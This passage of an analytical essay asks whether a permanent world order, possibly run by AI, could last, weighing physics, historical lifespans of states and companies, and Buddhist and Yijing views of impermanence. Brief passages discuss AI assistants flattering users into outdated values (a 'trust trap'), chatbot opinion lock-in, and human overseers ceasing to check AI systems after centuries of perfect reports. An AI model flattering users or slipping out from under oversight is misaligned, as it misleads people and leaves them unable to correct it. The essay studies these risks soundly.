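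An institution that repairs its files has to use this energy, because overwriting a corrupted copy erases what was there, but the amount is tiny. If a computer erased and rewrote all 25 petabytes in Finnveden's storage estimate every day for a billion years, the minimum energy needed would be about 58 kilowatt-hours, or two days' electricity for an average American home. Real memory chips use something like a billion times the minimum, which would still be only about 7 watts, less than the heat a sleeping person gives off.

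The second law thus implies that maintaining an order takes energy, but it does not determine when that order will end. It also concerns physical rather than political order. A country in revolt needs food and fuel just as a peaceful one does, and thermodynamics does not make anarchy more likely than monarchy.

### How long the energy will last

The dates below come from astronomy. Most of the later ones follow estimates by the physicist Freeman Dyson, who tried in his lectures *Time without end* (1979) to make the end of the universe a respectable subject for research. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (Krauss and Starkman, 2000) gives the figure for distant galaxies.

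| Event | Years from now, roughly |
|---|---|
| The Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable for complex life | 1–2 billion |
| Light from distant galaxies becomes impossible to detect | 2 trillion |
| Galaxies stop forming new stars | 1–100 trillion |
| The longest-lived stars burn out and cool | 100 trillion |
| Passing stars pull planets like the Earth away from their suns | 10¹⁵ |
| A black hole as heavy as the Sun evaporates | 10⁶⁴–10⁶⁷ |
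| A black hole as heavy as a galaxy evaporates | 10¹⁰⁰ |

Dyson also calculated that after about 10⁶⁵ years even a cold rock behaves like a liquid. Its atoms occasionally slip past one another, so the rock slowly flows into a sphere. This agrees with Cheng Yi's claim that even mountains change. Dyson assumed that protons never decay. If they do, all matter will eventually turn into radiation.

An end this distant is no practical objection to a design for a world order. The last ordinary stars would outlast an order meant to last a million years by a factor of over 100 million. Krauss and Starkman themselves think their limits on life may be of more philosophical than practical interest, since the limits apply only after some 10⁵⁰ to 10¹⁰⁰ years.

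### Whether life could go on forever

The limits do matter for the claim that *all* conditioned things end, because Dyson thought that life might be an exception. He argued that a society could live forever on a finite store of energy if it became colder and slower. This assumes that consciousness depends on structure and not on any particular material, so that life could move into bodies suited to the cold. The argument has five steps:

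1. A creature at half the temperature thinks half as fast.
2. Each thought also takes half as much energy, much as erasing a bit costs less in the cold. The creature therefore uses a quarter of the power.
3. A colder body is worse at losing heat, and the most it can radiate falls to an eighth.
4. Below some temperature, the creature would produce heat faster than it could lose it. To avoid this, it can hibernate for part of the time and keep radiating while it sleeps.
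5. If its temperature and its waking hours both fall at the right rate, the number of thoughts grows without limit while the total energy stays finite.

If the creatures' temperature and the fraction of time they are awake both fall in proportion to *t*^−*p*, where *t* is the age of the universe, their rate of thinking falls as *t*^−2*p* and their energy use as *t*^−3*p*. Over infinite time, their total thinking is infinite if *p* is at most 1/2, and their total energy use is finite if *p* is more than 1/3. Dyson chose 3/8, which meets both conditions. When the universe is 10,000 times its present age, the creatures would have about 1/32 of their starting temperature, think at 1/32 of their starting speed while awake, and be awake 1/32 of the time. They would need about 1,000 years to do what was once a year's thinking, but would use only about 1/32,000 of the power. Dyson calculated that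 a society as complex as present-day humanity could continue forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

Krauss and Starkman think an endless series of thoughts is impossible. One reason is dark energy, the unknown cause of the accelerating expansion of the universe. If its density is constant, space never cools below a very low minimum temperature. Each thought then requires at least a certain amount of energy, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts.

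They also argue that the plan would fail in any expanding universe. A hibernating creature needs an alarm clock, and a clock made of a finite number of particles will break one day, with nobody awake to mend it. A creature with a finite memory must erase old information to take in anything new, and erasing produces heat. To keep giving off heat it would have to keep dropping to lower energy levels, and a finite system has only so many of them. A mind that never erased anything could only reshuffle the same data. They concede that "an existence, even nirvana, might be possible without this", but they don't count it as life. (Buddhists would hardly count it as nirvana.)

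Dyson replied in *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001) that both sides were right, but about different kinds of life. Digital life stores information in separate states with a fixed energy gap between them. Once the temperature is far below that gap, nothing can change, so digital life must end. Analog life might continue forever, and Dyson's example is an intelligent dust cloud from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle. Such a cloud could keep expanding as it cooled, and the number of states available to its grains would keep growing.

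This distinction is awkward for the order that Finnveden and colleagues describe, because digital error correction works only on separate states such as 0 and 1. If Dyson is right, digital life can't last forever, and analog life would have to preserve its values without the technique that could keep them exact for a billion years.

Freese and Kinney (2002), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, found that on Dyson's assumptions, whether life can last forever depends on dark energy. They agree that life must end if the density of dark energy is constant. If the density falls quickly enough as the universe expands, the minimum temperature falls too, and thinking can continue. They suspect that new, lower energy levels would keep becoming available in such a universe, although they call this argument speculative. But a finite system could still store only a finite number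 of memories, so "while life itself may be immortal, any individual is doomed to mortality". *The Beginning and the End* (2013), which cites later work by Dyson, also states that endless hibernation fails if the expansion keeps accelerating. This is too broad, because life continues in some of Freese and Kinney's models in which the expansion accelerates.

### What dark-energy measurements leave open

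Astronomers don't yet know whether the density of dark energy is constant. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) is mapping almost 50 million galaxies, and its first three years of data suggest that dark energy is weakening. Adame, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *DESI DR2 Results IV*, combined these data with measurements of the oldest light in the universe and found that changing dark energy fit better than constant dark energy by 2.7 standard deviations. If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a preference this strong about once in 140 attempts. Adding supernovae (exploding stars) raised the preference to 3.2 standard deviations, or about once in 700 attempts. Particle physicists usually announce a discovery only when chance would produce the result less than once in a million attempts.

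Experts disagree sharply about the result. In *Dark energy could be fading*, Schilling (2026) quotes Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, as being "very convinced". The team puts the chance of a fluke at 1 in 50,000, but George Efstathiou, a cosmologist at Cambridge, says he is even more confident that their interpretation is wrong.

*Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas, 2026) gives one reason for caution. An analysis of DESI's first-year data used 1,829 supernovae, and leaving out the nearest 194 removed most of the evidence that dark energy is changing. Those 194 might have skewed the result if, for example, different surveys had calibrated their brightness differently. But the three-year data favour changing dark energy even without supernovae, so a problem with the supernovae can't be the whole explanation.

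Gialamas also fits a model in which dark energy can fall below zero. If it did, the universe would eventually stop expanding and collapse. The model gives this outcome a probability of 93.8%, but that figure depends on assumptions Gialamas made before looking at the data, and in the best-fitting version of the model the universe doesn't collapse. The figure also covers a collapse beginning at any time in the future. Dyson saw almost no hope for life in a collapsing universe, because the sky would keep getting hotter and digging into the Earth would let people survive only a few million years longer.

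The Euclid space telescope should help. *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)* (Aussel, 2026) gives June 2027 as the due date for the data that cosmologists need from its first release. But telescopes only measure how the universe has expanded so far, so any conclusion about the infinite future will always need a theory as well.

### How the doctrines compare with the law

| | What it covers | When things end | Direction | Exceptions | Grounds |
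|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second law | Isolated systems | No date | One way, towards disorder | Tiny chance fluctuations | Experiments and statistics |
| Early Buddhist impermanence | All conditioned things | Sooner or later | Worlds end and new ones form | Nirvana | Observation and the Buddha's authority |
| Momentariness | Everything real | At once | None | None | Definitions |
| Heraclitus on flux | The whole cosmos | Parts are always changing | Back and forth, in fixed measures | The world-order itself | Everyday examples |
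| *Yijing* | 64 types of situation | No date | Order and disorder alternate | The pattern of change | Seasons, history and divination |

The clearest conflict with the second law is over the direction of change. Heraclitus's fixed measures resemble the conservation of energy, which is the *first* law of thermodynamics. According to the second law, energy becomes less useful even though none disappears. Hot and cold water together can run a small engine, but the lukewarm water made by mixing them can't, although it contains just as much energy. Nothing in Heraclitus's surviving fragments corresponds to this loss. His example of the barley drink comes closer to modern physics, because stirring the drink takes work.

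Early Buddhists expected worlds to form again after the fire of the seven suns. In the 1930s the physicist Richard Tolman showed that in a universe that repeatedly expanded and collapsed, entropy would build up from one cycle to the next, so the cycles couldn't all be alike. Freese and Kinney mention cyclic universes as one way for life to start again, though perhaps with no memory of the previous cycle. The kind of collapse Gialamas describes would be hot, like the fire in the Buddhist story, but the model doesn't predict that a new world would follow. Physicists haven't ruled out recurring worlds, but they have no good evidence for them.

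The alternation in the *Yijing* doesn't conflict with the second law, because a kingdom isn't an isolated system. A ruined kingdom can recover as long as the Sun shines on its fields.

Momentariness is also a different kind of claim from the second law, because it is a claim about logic. Gokhale, in *Buddhist Approaches to Impermanence*, calls "whatever is real is momentary" analytic, meaning true because of how Dharmakīrti defined his terms. No measurement of heat could support or refute it, so it can't repeat or add to what physicists found by experiment.

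The early Buddhist doctrine of impermanence is mainly a generalisation from experience, which the Buddha extended to every case. Some Buddhists came close to making it true by definition, since one definition that Nāgārjuna examined includes destruction among the marks of anything conditioned. On that definition, a conditioned city must end, but someone would still have to show that a particular city is conditioned in this sense.

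The doctrine is also an instruction about attention. Gokhale places the Buddha's teaching on impermanence in several contexts, including observation and the practical task of ending suffering. In his last words, which Gokhale quotes, the Buddha reminds his monks that conditioned things decay and urges them to strive with care. Physicists can confirm that such things decay, but whether the advice is good depends on what people want and how they react to loss.

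Heraclitus seems to have proposed a law of nature, because his measures are supposed to hold everywhere and always. But he gave no figures to test. The *Yijing* offers a loose generalisation from the seasons and history, along with practical advice, such as guarding against trouble while things are going well.

### What is left for the doctrines to add

Physics supports much of what the doctrines have in common. Keeping anything in order takes energy, and no known source of energy lasts forever. Physicists can also say how much energy is needed and roughly how long a source will last, which none of the doctrines can do.

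Early Buddhists went further than the evidence in one respect, because their doctrine of impermanence rules out a society that never ends. The second law doesn't prove this claim. A society might never end if dark energy fades in the right way and Dyson is right about analog life, and physics has not so far ruled this out.

The doctrines' more useful additions concern people. In the story of the eighth king and the commentary on Ferrying Complete, disorder comes partly from neglect. This explanation is independent of the second law. Neglect could ruin a state within a single reign, even though the sun will keep supplying energy for billions of years.

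## Evidence on whether institutions and values wear out

The lifespans of past institutions can help a designer judge how soon neglect, invasion or revolt might end a new one. Researchers use these lifespans to estimate the hazard rate, which is an institution's risk of ending in a given year.

An order with a constant yearly risk *h* of ending has an even chance of lasting a million years if (1 − *h*)^1,000,000 = 1/2. For a small *h*, the left side is almost exactly *e*^(−1,000,000*h*), so *h* is ln 2 divided by a million, or about 7 in 10 million. Toby Ord's estimate of the risk from natural disasters alone is higher, at about 10 in 10 million a year.

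### Whether states age

Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, examined whether states become more likely to end as they get older. They took 324 states that existed between 2000 BC and AD 1800 from MOROS, a database that members of the team had built, and compared them with 291 polities from another database, Seshat. A state's risk of ending within a year rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off. If states didn't age, that risk would have stayed constant. People age much more relentlessly. A person's risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*.

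Luke Kemp, a member of the team, explains in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025) that the pattern remained when they left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived. They also tried early and late dates for each state, because historians often disagree on the dates. The end of the Byzantine Empire, for example, could be dated to 1453, to 1204, or to the 7th century, when it lost much of its territory.

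Lifespans alone can't explain why older states were more fragile. The team suggests environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that enrich a few people at everyone else's expense. Some evidence that societies lose resilience comes from the Pueblo maize farmers of the American Southwest, who went through crises around AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Their population recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before each collapse. But as Scheffer says in Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023), such data don't exist for most premodern states. He adds that a state's form of government made very little difference to its chances of survival.

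Ciliberti (2025), in *On the Life Cycle of Empires*, found that older empires were no more likely to end than younger ones. The 168 empires in the study lasted 298 years on average, and their lifespans fit a constant risk of ending of about 1 in 300 a year. Samuel Arbesman had earlier found the same pattern in about 40 ancient empires.

The choice of cases may explain part of the disagreement. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) lists 30 polities that the database leaves out because their dates or statehood were too uncertain. They include Elam and the Venetian Empire, and Ciliberti counts Elam and the Republic of Venice among the five longest-lived empires. Leaving out long-lived cases makes the risk of ending at an old age look higher. But a statistical test on 168 empires could easily miss a moderate rise in risk with age. Scheffer and colleagues have more cases and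 two databases that agree, so some early ageing seems more likely than none.

For an order meant to last a million years, the cause of the risk matters much more than whether the risk rises for the first two centuries. A world government would have no foreign invaders, but it could still wear out from within. Ciliberti found that empires lasting less than three centuries usually ended without shrinking first, and suspects sudden outside shocks, such as invasions or climate crises. Tim Kohler, who co-wrote the ageing study, argues that droughts and catastrophes often only trigger the collapse of a society that is already weak.

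Something can be wearing out even if its risk of ending stays constant. Haywood reports in *Here today, gone tomorrow?* that the reigns of Chinese emperors between 221 BCE and 1911 CE ended at a constant rate, half of them within ten years. The emperors aged, but other dangers, such as plots and wars, were presumably large enough to hide the effect of aging.

Both sets of figures also depend on what counts as an end. MOROS counts both a coup that replaces one Chinese dynasty with another and Rome's change from republic to empire as ends. Ciliberti treats Rome and Byzantium as one empire but each Chinese dynasty as a separate one. A change of dynasty would be an end for a founder who wanted to keep one family on the throne, but a founder who wanted China to have an emperor could have counted more than two thousand years as a single success.

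Values can last longer still. The Buddhist monastic order has outlived every Indian state of the Buddha's time, although its rules and teachings have changed from place to place. The statistics are therefore stronger evidence against fixed states than against fixed values or a fixed rule for change. Tim Lenton, another co-author, said in a University of Exeter announcement that some societies survived crises and lasted much longer, but "had to reinvent themselves in the process".

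### Companies

Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, applied similar methods to more than 25,000 companies publicly traded in North America between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped reporting them. A company's risk of dying hardly depended on its age, though it was slightly lower in the first few years. Half of the companies disappeared within about ten years, whatever their industry.

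Many of these companies hadn't failed. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45% of the deaths, and bankruptcy and liquidation together for only 8%. In *Why Do Companies Fail?* (2016), the Reserve Bank of Australia estimated that older companies were less likely to fail than younger ones of the same size and debt.

| | Yearly risk of ending | Has an even chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|
| Listed company | about 7% | 10 years |
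| Empire | about 0.3% | 200 years |
| The order a designer wants | about 0.00007% | 1 million years |

Averages can hide rare exceptions, though. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if 100 million companies each had a constant 10% risk of disappearing every year, about 4,500 would reach age 100 and none would reach 200. But several companies have lasted for centuries, and the Japanese builder Kongo Gumi, founded in 578, did not go into liquidation until 2006.

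One explanation is that a few companies are much sturdier than the rest. Suppose that one company in 10,000 has a yearly risk of 0.1% and the others have a risk of 10%. Nobody could detect the sturdy companies by counting deaths over the first decade, but they would make up almost all the survivors after 200 years. States may vary in the same way. Their average lifespan shows that durable designs have been rare but can't rule them out.

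### Hanson on rot

A company can last and still get worse. In *Will World Government Rot?*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson cites Daepp and colleagues' finding that companies' death rate doesn't change with age, but points out that older firms grow more slowly. He thinks firms, software, legal systems and empires all rot, and asks whether a world government would too.

Software is the clearest example of how this happens. As programmers gradually add features and adapt old code to new machines, parts that used to be separate come to depend on one another. Changes then take more work, because each one can break something elsewhere. Programmers can restore some flexibility by refactoring, which means reorganising the code without changing what it does, but they nearly always replace a large system eventually with one written from scratch.

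Hanson thinks laws become tangled in a similar way. The emperor Justinian had Roman law restructured and simplified in the 6th century, and Napoleon later adapted the result. (The Vajjians' rule against adding new laws would slow this kind of rot, but it would also stop them from dealing with new problems.)

By contrast, although individual organisms die, the living world as a whole keeps producing new forms, and so do industries made up of many diverse firms. Competition seems to renew them. Industries with only a few dominant firms innovate much less. Hanson thinks strict, globally coordinated regulation held back nuclear power. A world government would have no outside competitors, so its officials would be freer to fight over the spoils and suppress dissent. If it failed, it would fail everywhere at once. Hanson wonders whether a very simple government made of largely independent parts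 could avoid this, but he doesn't answer.

Much of this evidence concerns decline in quality, and an institution can decline for a long time without collapsing. Companies abandon old software because they can buy or write something better, but a decayed world government might last because nothing was available to replace it. Hanson therefore gives a stronger reason to expect that a permanent order would become bad than that it would fall.

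Competition also renews a system by replacing some of its members. A founder who wants human life to flourish in some form could accept that, but one who wants a particular religion to survive could not, since that religion might lose. The genetic code is an example of a durable rule for change in the living world. Almost every organism uses nearly the same code, which has lasted more than three billion years while countless species disappeared. But this is only one case, and nobody would be here to notice it if life had died out.

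### The roulette ball

In his 2025 essay for Forethought, MacAskill uses the analogy of a roulette ball that eventually settles to answer people who think the effects of anything we do now will fade over time.

The analogy shows that moving for a long time doesn't prove that something will move forever. But a roulette ball settles because friction uses up its energy and the croupier leaves the wheel alone. Societies get a new push whenever a generation grows up, a river changes course or someone invents something. To show that societies will settle, MacAskill has to show that these pushes will stop or become too weak to matter.

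His other image, a ball rolling over hills until it reaches a valley, allows for later pushes. In simple physical models of a ball that receives random jolts, its average escape time grows exponentially with the depth of the valley. If a valley holds the ball for about a thousand years, one twice as deep might hold it for about a million. So if the jolts stayed the same size, even moderately better defences could make an order last far longer.

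MacAskill also expects the jolts to become smaller, partly because AI officials would never die and a world government would have no rivals. AI would be better at removing some causes of decay than others.

| Cause of decay | What AI could remove | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers die or neglect their duties | Dependence on human officials | Flaws that all the AI officials share |
| Foreign attack | Rival states, if there is a world government | Splits within that government |
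| Inequality and misrule | The ability of the poor to revolt | The misrule |
| Environmental damage | Ignorance of the damage | Rulers who don't care about it |
| Tangled laws and software | Most of the work of rewriting them | Mistakes and changed meanings in the new version |
| Unforeseen events | Some of the surprise | Whatever the AI systems also fail to foresee |

Even a small remaining risk matters a great deal over a million years. If a world order started with the average risk of Ciliberti's empires, AI would have to remove all but about 1/5,000 of that risk to give it an even chance of lasting a million years. Removing 99% would raise its expected lifespan to about 30,000 years, but its chance of lasting a million would still be less than 1 in 100 trillion.

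The calculation assumes that the remaining risk stays constant. An order that became safer as it aged, as in MacAskill's idea of lock-in escape velocity, would have much better odds of surviving. *Theories and Models* describes a more general claim by the writer Nassim Taleb, who thinks that the longer a human venture has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. The states in MOROS and Ciliberti's empires didn't follow this pattern. Their rulers had no AI, so MacAskill can fairly call them a poor guide. But in that case, the argument for an order lasting a million years rests on claims about technology, with no track record behind them.

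### A feedback loop between people and chatbots

Values could also stop changing without a government to enforce them. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI language models learn opinions from people, repeat them with an air of authority, and then learn again from the people they have influenced. The paper supports this with a theorem, simulations and records of real conversations.

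In the theorem, people try to estimate an unknown quantity with the help of one AI adviser. They don't talk to one another.

1. In each round, everyone makes their own measurement, which contains some random error.
2. Everyone tells the AI what they now believe, and the AI combines these beliefs and announces the result.
3. Everyone treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it includes their own earlier belief. They therefore count the same evidence twice.

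Let *n* be the number of people, *a* the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and *b* the weight each person gives to the AI's. If *nab* is 1 or less, everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is more than 1, they have no chance of reaching it. With 100 people, *nab* exceeds 1 when both weights are just above 0.1.

Each trip round the loop multiplies an old opinion's weight by roughly the product *nab*. If that product is 1.1, an error made at the start has nearly 14,000 times its original weight after 100 trips. New measurements are added only one at a time, so they can't outweigh the old error.

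The paper clearly explains how people could become permanently certain of something false. This can happen only if they never discover that the AI is repeating their own views, and if they keep trusting it enough. The paper acknowledges that people tend to give each voice less weight in a larger group, and that fact-checking and AI knowledge from other sources both work against lock-in. The theorem concerns a question with a true answer, so it can't show which values people should have converged on, or whether they should have converged at all.

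For the simulations, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people and the authority they consulted. The agents' starting opinions came from a Reddit debating forum and covered four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read all their opinions and announced a summary, and the agents revised their own. On a scale from 0 to 1, the groups ended near 0.1 or 0.9 on every topic, including one where their average had started close to the middle.

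Some agents changed sides completely, so the loop didn't just preserve what each one first believed. But the agents received no new evidence from outside, which Qiu and colleagues list as a limitation. A group that can consult only a summary of its own beliefs might well converge even if real people wouldn't.

The real conversations come from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 chats between ChatGPT models and 167,062 users over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three model updates they could test. They also ran six versions of an analysis that followed the most active 1% of users. All six pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

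This is weak evidence of a loop. People can discuss the same few concepts while disagreeing about them, so a narrower range of topics needn't mean a narrower range of values. Something else might have changed at the same time as the models. The paper calls its results preliminary. The models are old, and a year of chats can't show whether any loss of variety would last for a century.

If the loop is real, it points towards stagnation, but an early accident could decide which opinion won. So anyone who wanted to preserve a *chosen* set of values would have to control what the AI told people, instead of just leaving the loop to run.

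### Values that follow the world late

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, assumes instead that the world keeps changing and that people's values need to change with it. In its model, each person has an AI assistant that keeps a gradually updated record of their values. Three main forces act on those values: the assistant pulls them back towards its record, neighbours pull them towards the local average, and experience pulls them towards whatever values work best in present conditions.

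For one person and one assistant in a steadily changing world, the paper derives how far the person's values fall behind. Let *α* be the strength of the assistant's pull, *λ* the speed at which it updates its record, and *w* the strength of learning from experience. The delay, measured in steps of the model, is

(*α* + *λ*) / (*λw*).

With the paper's usual settings (*α* = 0.1, *λ* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05), the delay is 40 steps, compared with 20 for someone whose assistant has no influence. If *α* rises to 0.5, the delay becomes 120 steps. An assistant that updates faster causes less delay, so if *λ* were 1 and *α* stayed at 0.1, the delay would be 22 steps.

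Under steady change, people's values in this model keep changing as fast as the world does, but with a delay. A person might accept a new norm 120 steps after it became useful, and by then be falling behind on the next one. The paper nonetheless presents this as a model of value lock-in.

A sudden change does more damage. In one simulation, Tomašev and colleagues moved the best values a long way at step 30 of 150. People with weakly influential assistants recovered quickly. People with strongly influential ones stayed badly adapted and kept using them because each assistant still agreed with its user. The researchers call this a trust trap. Flattery makes it worse by hiding how outdated the assistant's record is.

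Even this trap probably isn't permanent. With the usual values of *λ* and *w*, the paper's equations imply that the remaining gap eventually halves about every 90 steps when *α* is 0.5, and about every 30 steps when *α* is 0.1. The strongly influenced group would therefore catch up if the simulation ran long enough without a new shock.

The two papers reach different results largely because they treat evidence differently. In the theorem by Qiu and colleagues, shared confidence grows until new measurements count for almost nothing. In the DeepMind model, experience always has the same influence, so it eventually prevails. Little long-term data supports either assumption. Qiu and colleagues propose experiments in which a browser extension alters the chatbot replies that people see. Such an experiment could test whether people who have heard their own views repeated for months become less responsive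 to new facts.

Tomašev and colleagues also assume that conditions keep changing, so their model can't show that values must change. A world government might hold conditions steady, and people's values could then settle. It might also censor what people learn. If censorship cut *w* to a tenth of its usual level, the delay would grow from 40 steps to 400, but values would still change with conditions. To stop that completely, the government would have to reduce *w* to zero, so that nobody learned anything from experience about how to live.

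## Whether "it will not last" is a reason not to build it

Even if every world order will end one day, it doesn't follow that nobody should build one. People buy cut flowers knowing they will wilt within a week. In the collection by Nyanaponika and colleagues, the English monk Ñāṇamoli treats impermanence first as a description of how things are, and then as a basis for judging them. Moving from the description to a judgment requires a further premise about what people value or how they behave.

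At least five arguments supply such a premise.

| Argument | Source | Fact | Further premise | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futility | Piyadassi, a Sri Lankan monk | The order will end | Work on something that will end is wasted | Don't build it |
| Attachment | Early Buddhist discourses | The order will change and end | People who cling to what changes suffer | Don't cling to it |
| Complacency | The *Great Commentary* on the *Yijing* | The order can fail | Success makes people less watchful | Watch hardest when things go well |
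| Brittleness | Heraclitus and the *Yijing* commentators | Pressure for change keeps arising | Blocked pressure builds up until the order collapses | Let small changes through |
| Fallibility | MacAskill | Our idea of a perfect society is probably wrong | A lasting order preserves its founders' mistakes | Don't fix the design |

One can test how much the doctrine of impermanence contributes to each argument by replacing it with the widely accepted fact that things change. If the advice still follows, a designer could have reached it without the doctrine.

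### Futility

Piyadassi, another contributor to the collection, describes people who imagine they can give an uncertain world a solid basis. He writes of their "futile enthusiasm" for worldly improvement, and adds that nations and civilisations rise and die away like waves. His main point is that nobody will find lasting security this way, which is true if everything ends. But the conclusion that improving the world is pointless also requires the premise that work on temporary things is wasted, which is false of most things people do. A surgeon who gives a patient thirty more years has not wasted the operation, even though the patient eventually dies.

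Futility is the only argument that really needs the doctrine of impermanence, because the fact that things change doesn't show that they end. Something could keep changing and never end. But the argument works only against a designer who wants an order to last literally forever and sees no value in anything less, and the second law of thermodynamics would give that designer almost as strong a reason not to build it.

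Some Buddhists reject the argument too. The Vietnamese Zen teacher Thich Nhat Hanh warned against complaining that everything is impermanent "and therefore not worth living for". In *Impermanence*, he explains that people who know a loved one is impermanent will cherish that person more. Lion's Roar's *Looking Deeply into Impermanence, No-self, and Nirvana* gives his example of a grain of corn, which could never become a stalk if it were permanent. The Buddha's last words combine a reminder that things decay with a call for diligence, which suggests he did not think impermanence made effort futile.

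### Attachment

The argument from attachment concerns a founder's state of mind. Piyadassi gives the general rule that "all things when clung to fail." In a discourse that Ñāṇamoli quotes, a monk who often contemplates impermanence finds that his mind recoils from gain, honour and renown, as a cock's feather shrinks from a fire.

The things people cling to plausibly fail to give them the security they wanted, but clinging doesn't make the things themselves fail. A miser's gold lasts as long as anyone else's. The lesson is about how to build, since a founder can work hard on a constitution without staking all personal happiness on its survival.

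The advice also holds if "it will not last" is weakened to "it might not last". The Greek Stoic Epictetus recommended reminding yourself that your favourite jug is only a jug, so that you won't be upset when it breaks. This makes sense as long as the jug might break, whether or not every jug eventually will.

The advice fits a long-lasting order badly in one respect, because its mortal founders would never see it fall. They would be more likely to suffer from seeing it change, for example when their grandchildren amended a favourite clause. A founder who couldn't bear this might try to make every clause unamendable. So attachment can lead to bad design as well as unhappiness, and it would be more dangerous in rulers who never died.

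### Complacency

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the *Great Commentary* links the *Yijing*'s warnings to the struggle between King Wen and the last Shang ruler, whose brutality helped bring down his dynasty. It concludes that someone "conscious of danger creates peace for himself", while someone who takes things lightly brings about his own downfall.

The statements for the book's first hexagram illustrate the same thought with a dragon. It is hidden at first, then emerges, wavers and finally flies. At the top it becomes an "arrogant dragon" that will have regrets. According to the encyclopedia, the lesson is to avoid becoming this dragon when everything looks perfect but decline is near.

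A town that hasn't flooded for sixty years may be tempted to stop inspecting its dykes. The river is no less dangerous than before, so the town is less safe than its record suggests. The case for continuing to inspect requires only that floods are possible. The doctrine that every town must end adds nothing to that case, and could weaken it by leading people to think inspection makes no difference.

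Belief in the doctrine might still be useful as a reminder. But people can ignore a reminder, and Han rulers read the same book as support for an eternal empire. An institution run by AI might not need the reminder, because AI systems could inspect the dykes every day without getting bored. The risk would then be that the people who were supposed to check the AI systems stop doing so after a few centuries of perfect reports.

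### Brittleness

Heraclitus's barley drink separates unless someone stirs it, and Cheng Yi thought that whatever is fixed can't be constant. The idea is more political in the commentary on the order of the hexagrams, whose writers, according to the encyclopedia, saw a recurring danger of corruption and disintegration and stressed the need to renew the political order. Hexagram 49, Radical Change, stands for replacing corrupt leaders, and the next hexagram stands for restructuring the whole system.

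The full argument, which none of these writers quite states, is that suppressed change returns as collapse. It requires pressure to build up while the order holds, and sometimes this happens. For much of the 20th century, the United States tried to put out every forest fire quickly. In dry western forests that used to burn lightly every few years, dead wood and young trees accumulated, and later fires were far more destructive. But a refrigerator also resists change constantly, and if the power fails after ten years, the food warms up at the usual rate because the heat kept out over those years hasn't accumulated.

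Anyone designing a permanent world order needs to know whether political discontent builds up over time or fades. It probably builds up if people remember old injuries and have no way to remove bad officials. It might not if the government removes the causes of discontent as they arise. A very capable tyranny could also remove the discontent while leaving its causes in place, for example by designing citizens who approve of the regime. The argument from brittleness gives no reason to expect such a regime to collapse.

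The argument is just as strong if it rests on the fact that things change instead of the doctrine of impermanence. This fact explains why new pressures keep arising, but only evidence about particular societies can show whether they accumulate.

### Fallibility

MacAskill's argument in the essay on viatopia that Forethought published has no premise about impermanence:

1. Past designs for a perfect society mostly contained serious mistakes, though their authors were confident.
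2. We have no good reason to think we are the exception.
3. So our design probably contains serious mistakes too.
4. A lasting order would keep those mistakes in force.
5. So we should not try to make our design last.

The doctrine of impermanence slightly weakens the argument from fallibility. If every order were sure to collapse within a century, a mistaken design could do at most a century of harm. The argument would be stronger in a universe where nothing wore out and laws stayed enforceable forever, because a mistake would never go away.

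The argument depends instead on whether a fixed arrangement would be good more often than one people can revise. In a simple model, an arrangement is either good or bad. If a society can revise its arrangement, people correct a bad one with probability *c* in any year and spoil a good one with probability *m*. Over a very long time, the arrangement is good in about *c*/(*c* + *m*) of the years. If the founders fix their design, it is good in every year with probability *p*, their chance of having been right. Fixing it gives more good years on average only if *p* is greater than *c*/(*c* + *m*).

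If people take 50 years on average to correct a bad arrangement and 200 years to spoil a good one, *c*/(*c* + *m*) is 80%. Founders who are 60% sure their design is good should leave it open to change. But if later generations spoil good arrangements as quickly as they correct bad ones, the figure is 50%, and the founders should make their design permanent.

MacAskill assumes that our descendants will be more enlightened than we are. Each generation finds earlier utopias obviously wrong, but this is weaker evidence for his assumption than it seems, since people would also reject their ancestors' ideals if values merely drifted. Some rejections are better supported. Plato's plan for rulers to arrange who has children with whom looks bad for reasons anyone can state, including its effects on the people involved. Even so, the argument for leaving a world order open to revision needs some reason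 to expect revisions to improve it, as well as a reason to distrust its founders.

### If nothing is final, tyranny isn't either

The doctrine of impermanence can also be used to argue against worries about lock-in, chiefly the fear that a cruel regime will use AI to make itself permanent. If nothing conditioned is permanent, no regime can do this. In a talk published as Plum Village's *Living Tradition of Meditation Practice P G 8*, Nhat Hanh says that thanks to impermanence, "a dictatorship can hope to become a democracy".

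This objection is serious, partly because fear of a permanent tyranny can itself do harm. People who believe such a tyranny is possible may accept drastic measures to prevent it, including the kind of central power that Hanson considers dangerous. If it is impossible, they would be taking that risk to prevent something that could not happen. Belief in impermanence may also help people resist dictators, who like to seem permanent. Citizens who think a regime will last forever have little reason to risk their lives opposing it, but if enough of them expect it to fall, it may fall sooner.

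The objection also removes a problem from the usual case against lock-in. If a tyranny could last forever, one might count it as infinitely bad. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it would then outweigh every finite good, and nobody could sensibly compare the risk with anything else, such as the deaths caused by delaying a cure. If every tyranny ends, its harm is finite, and people can compare it with other harms.

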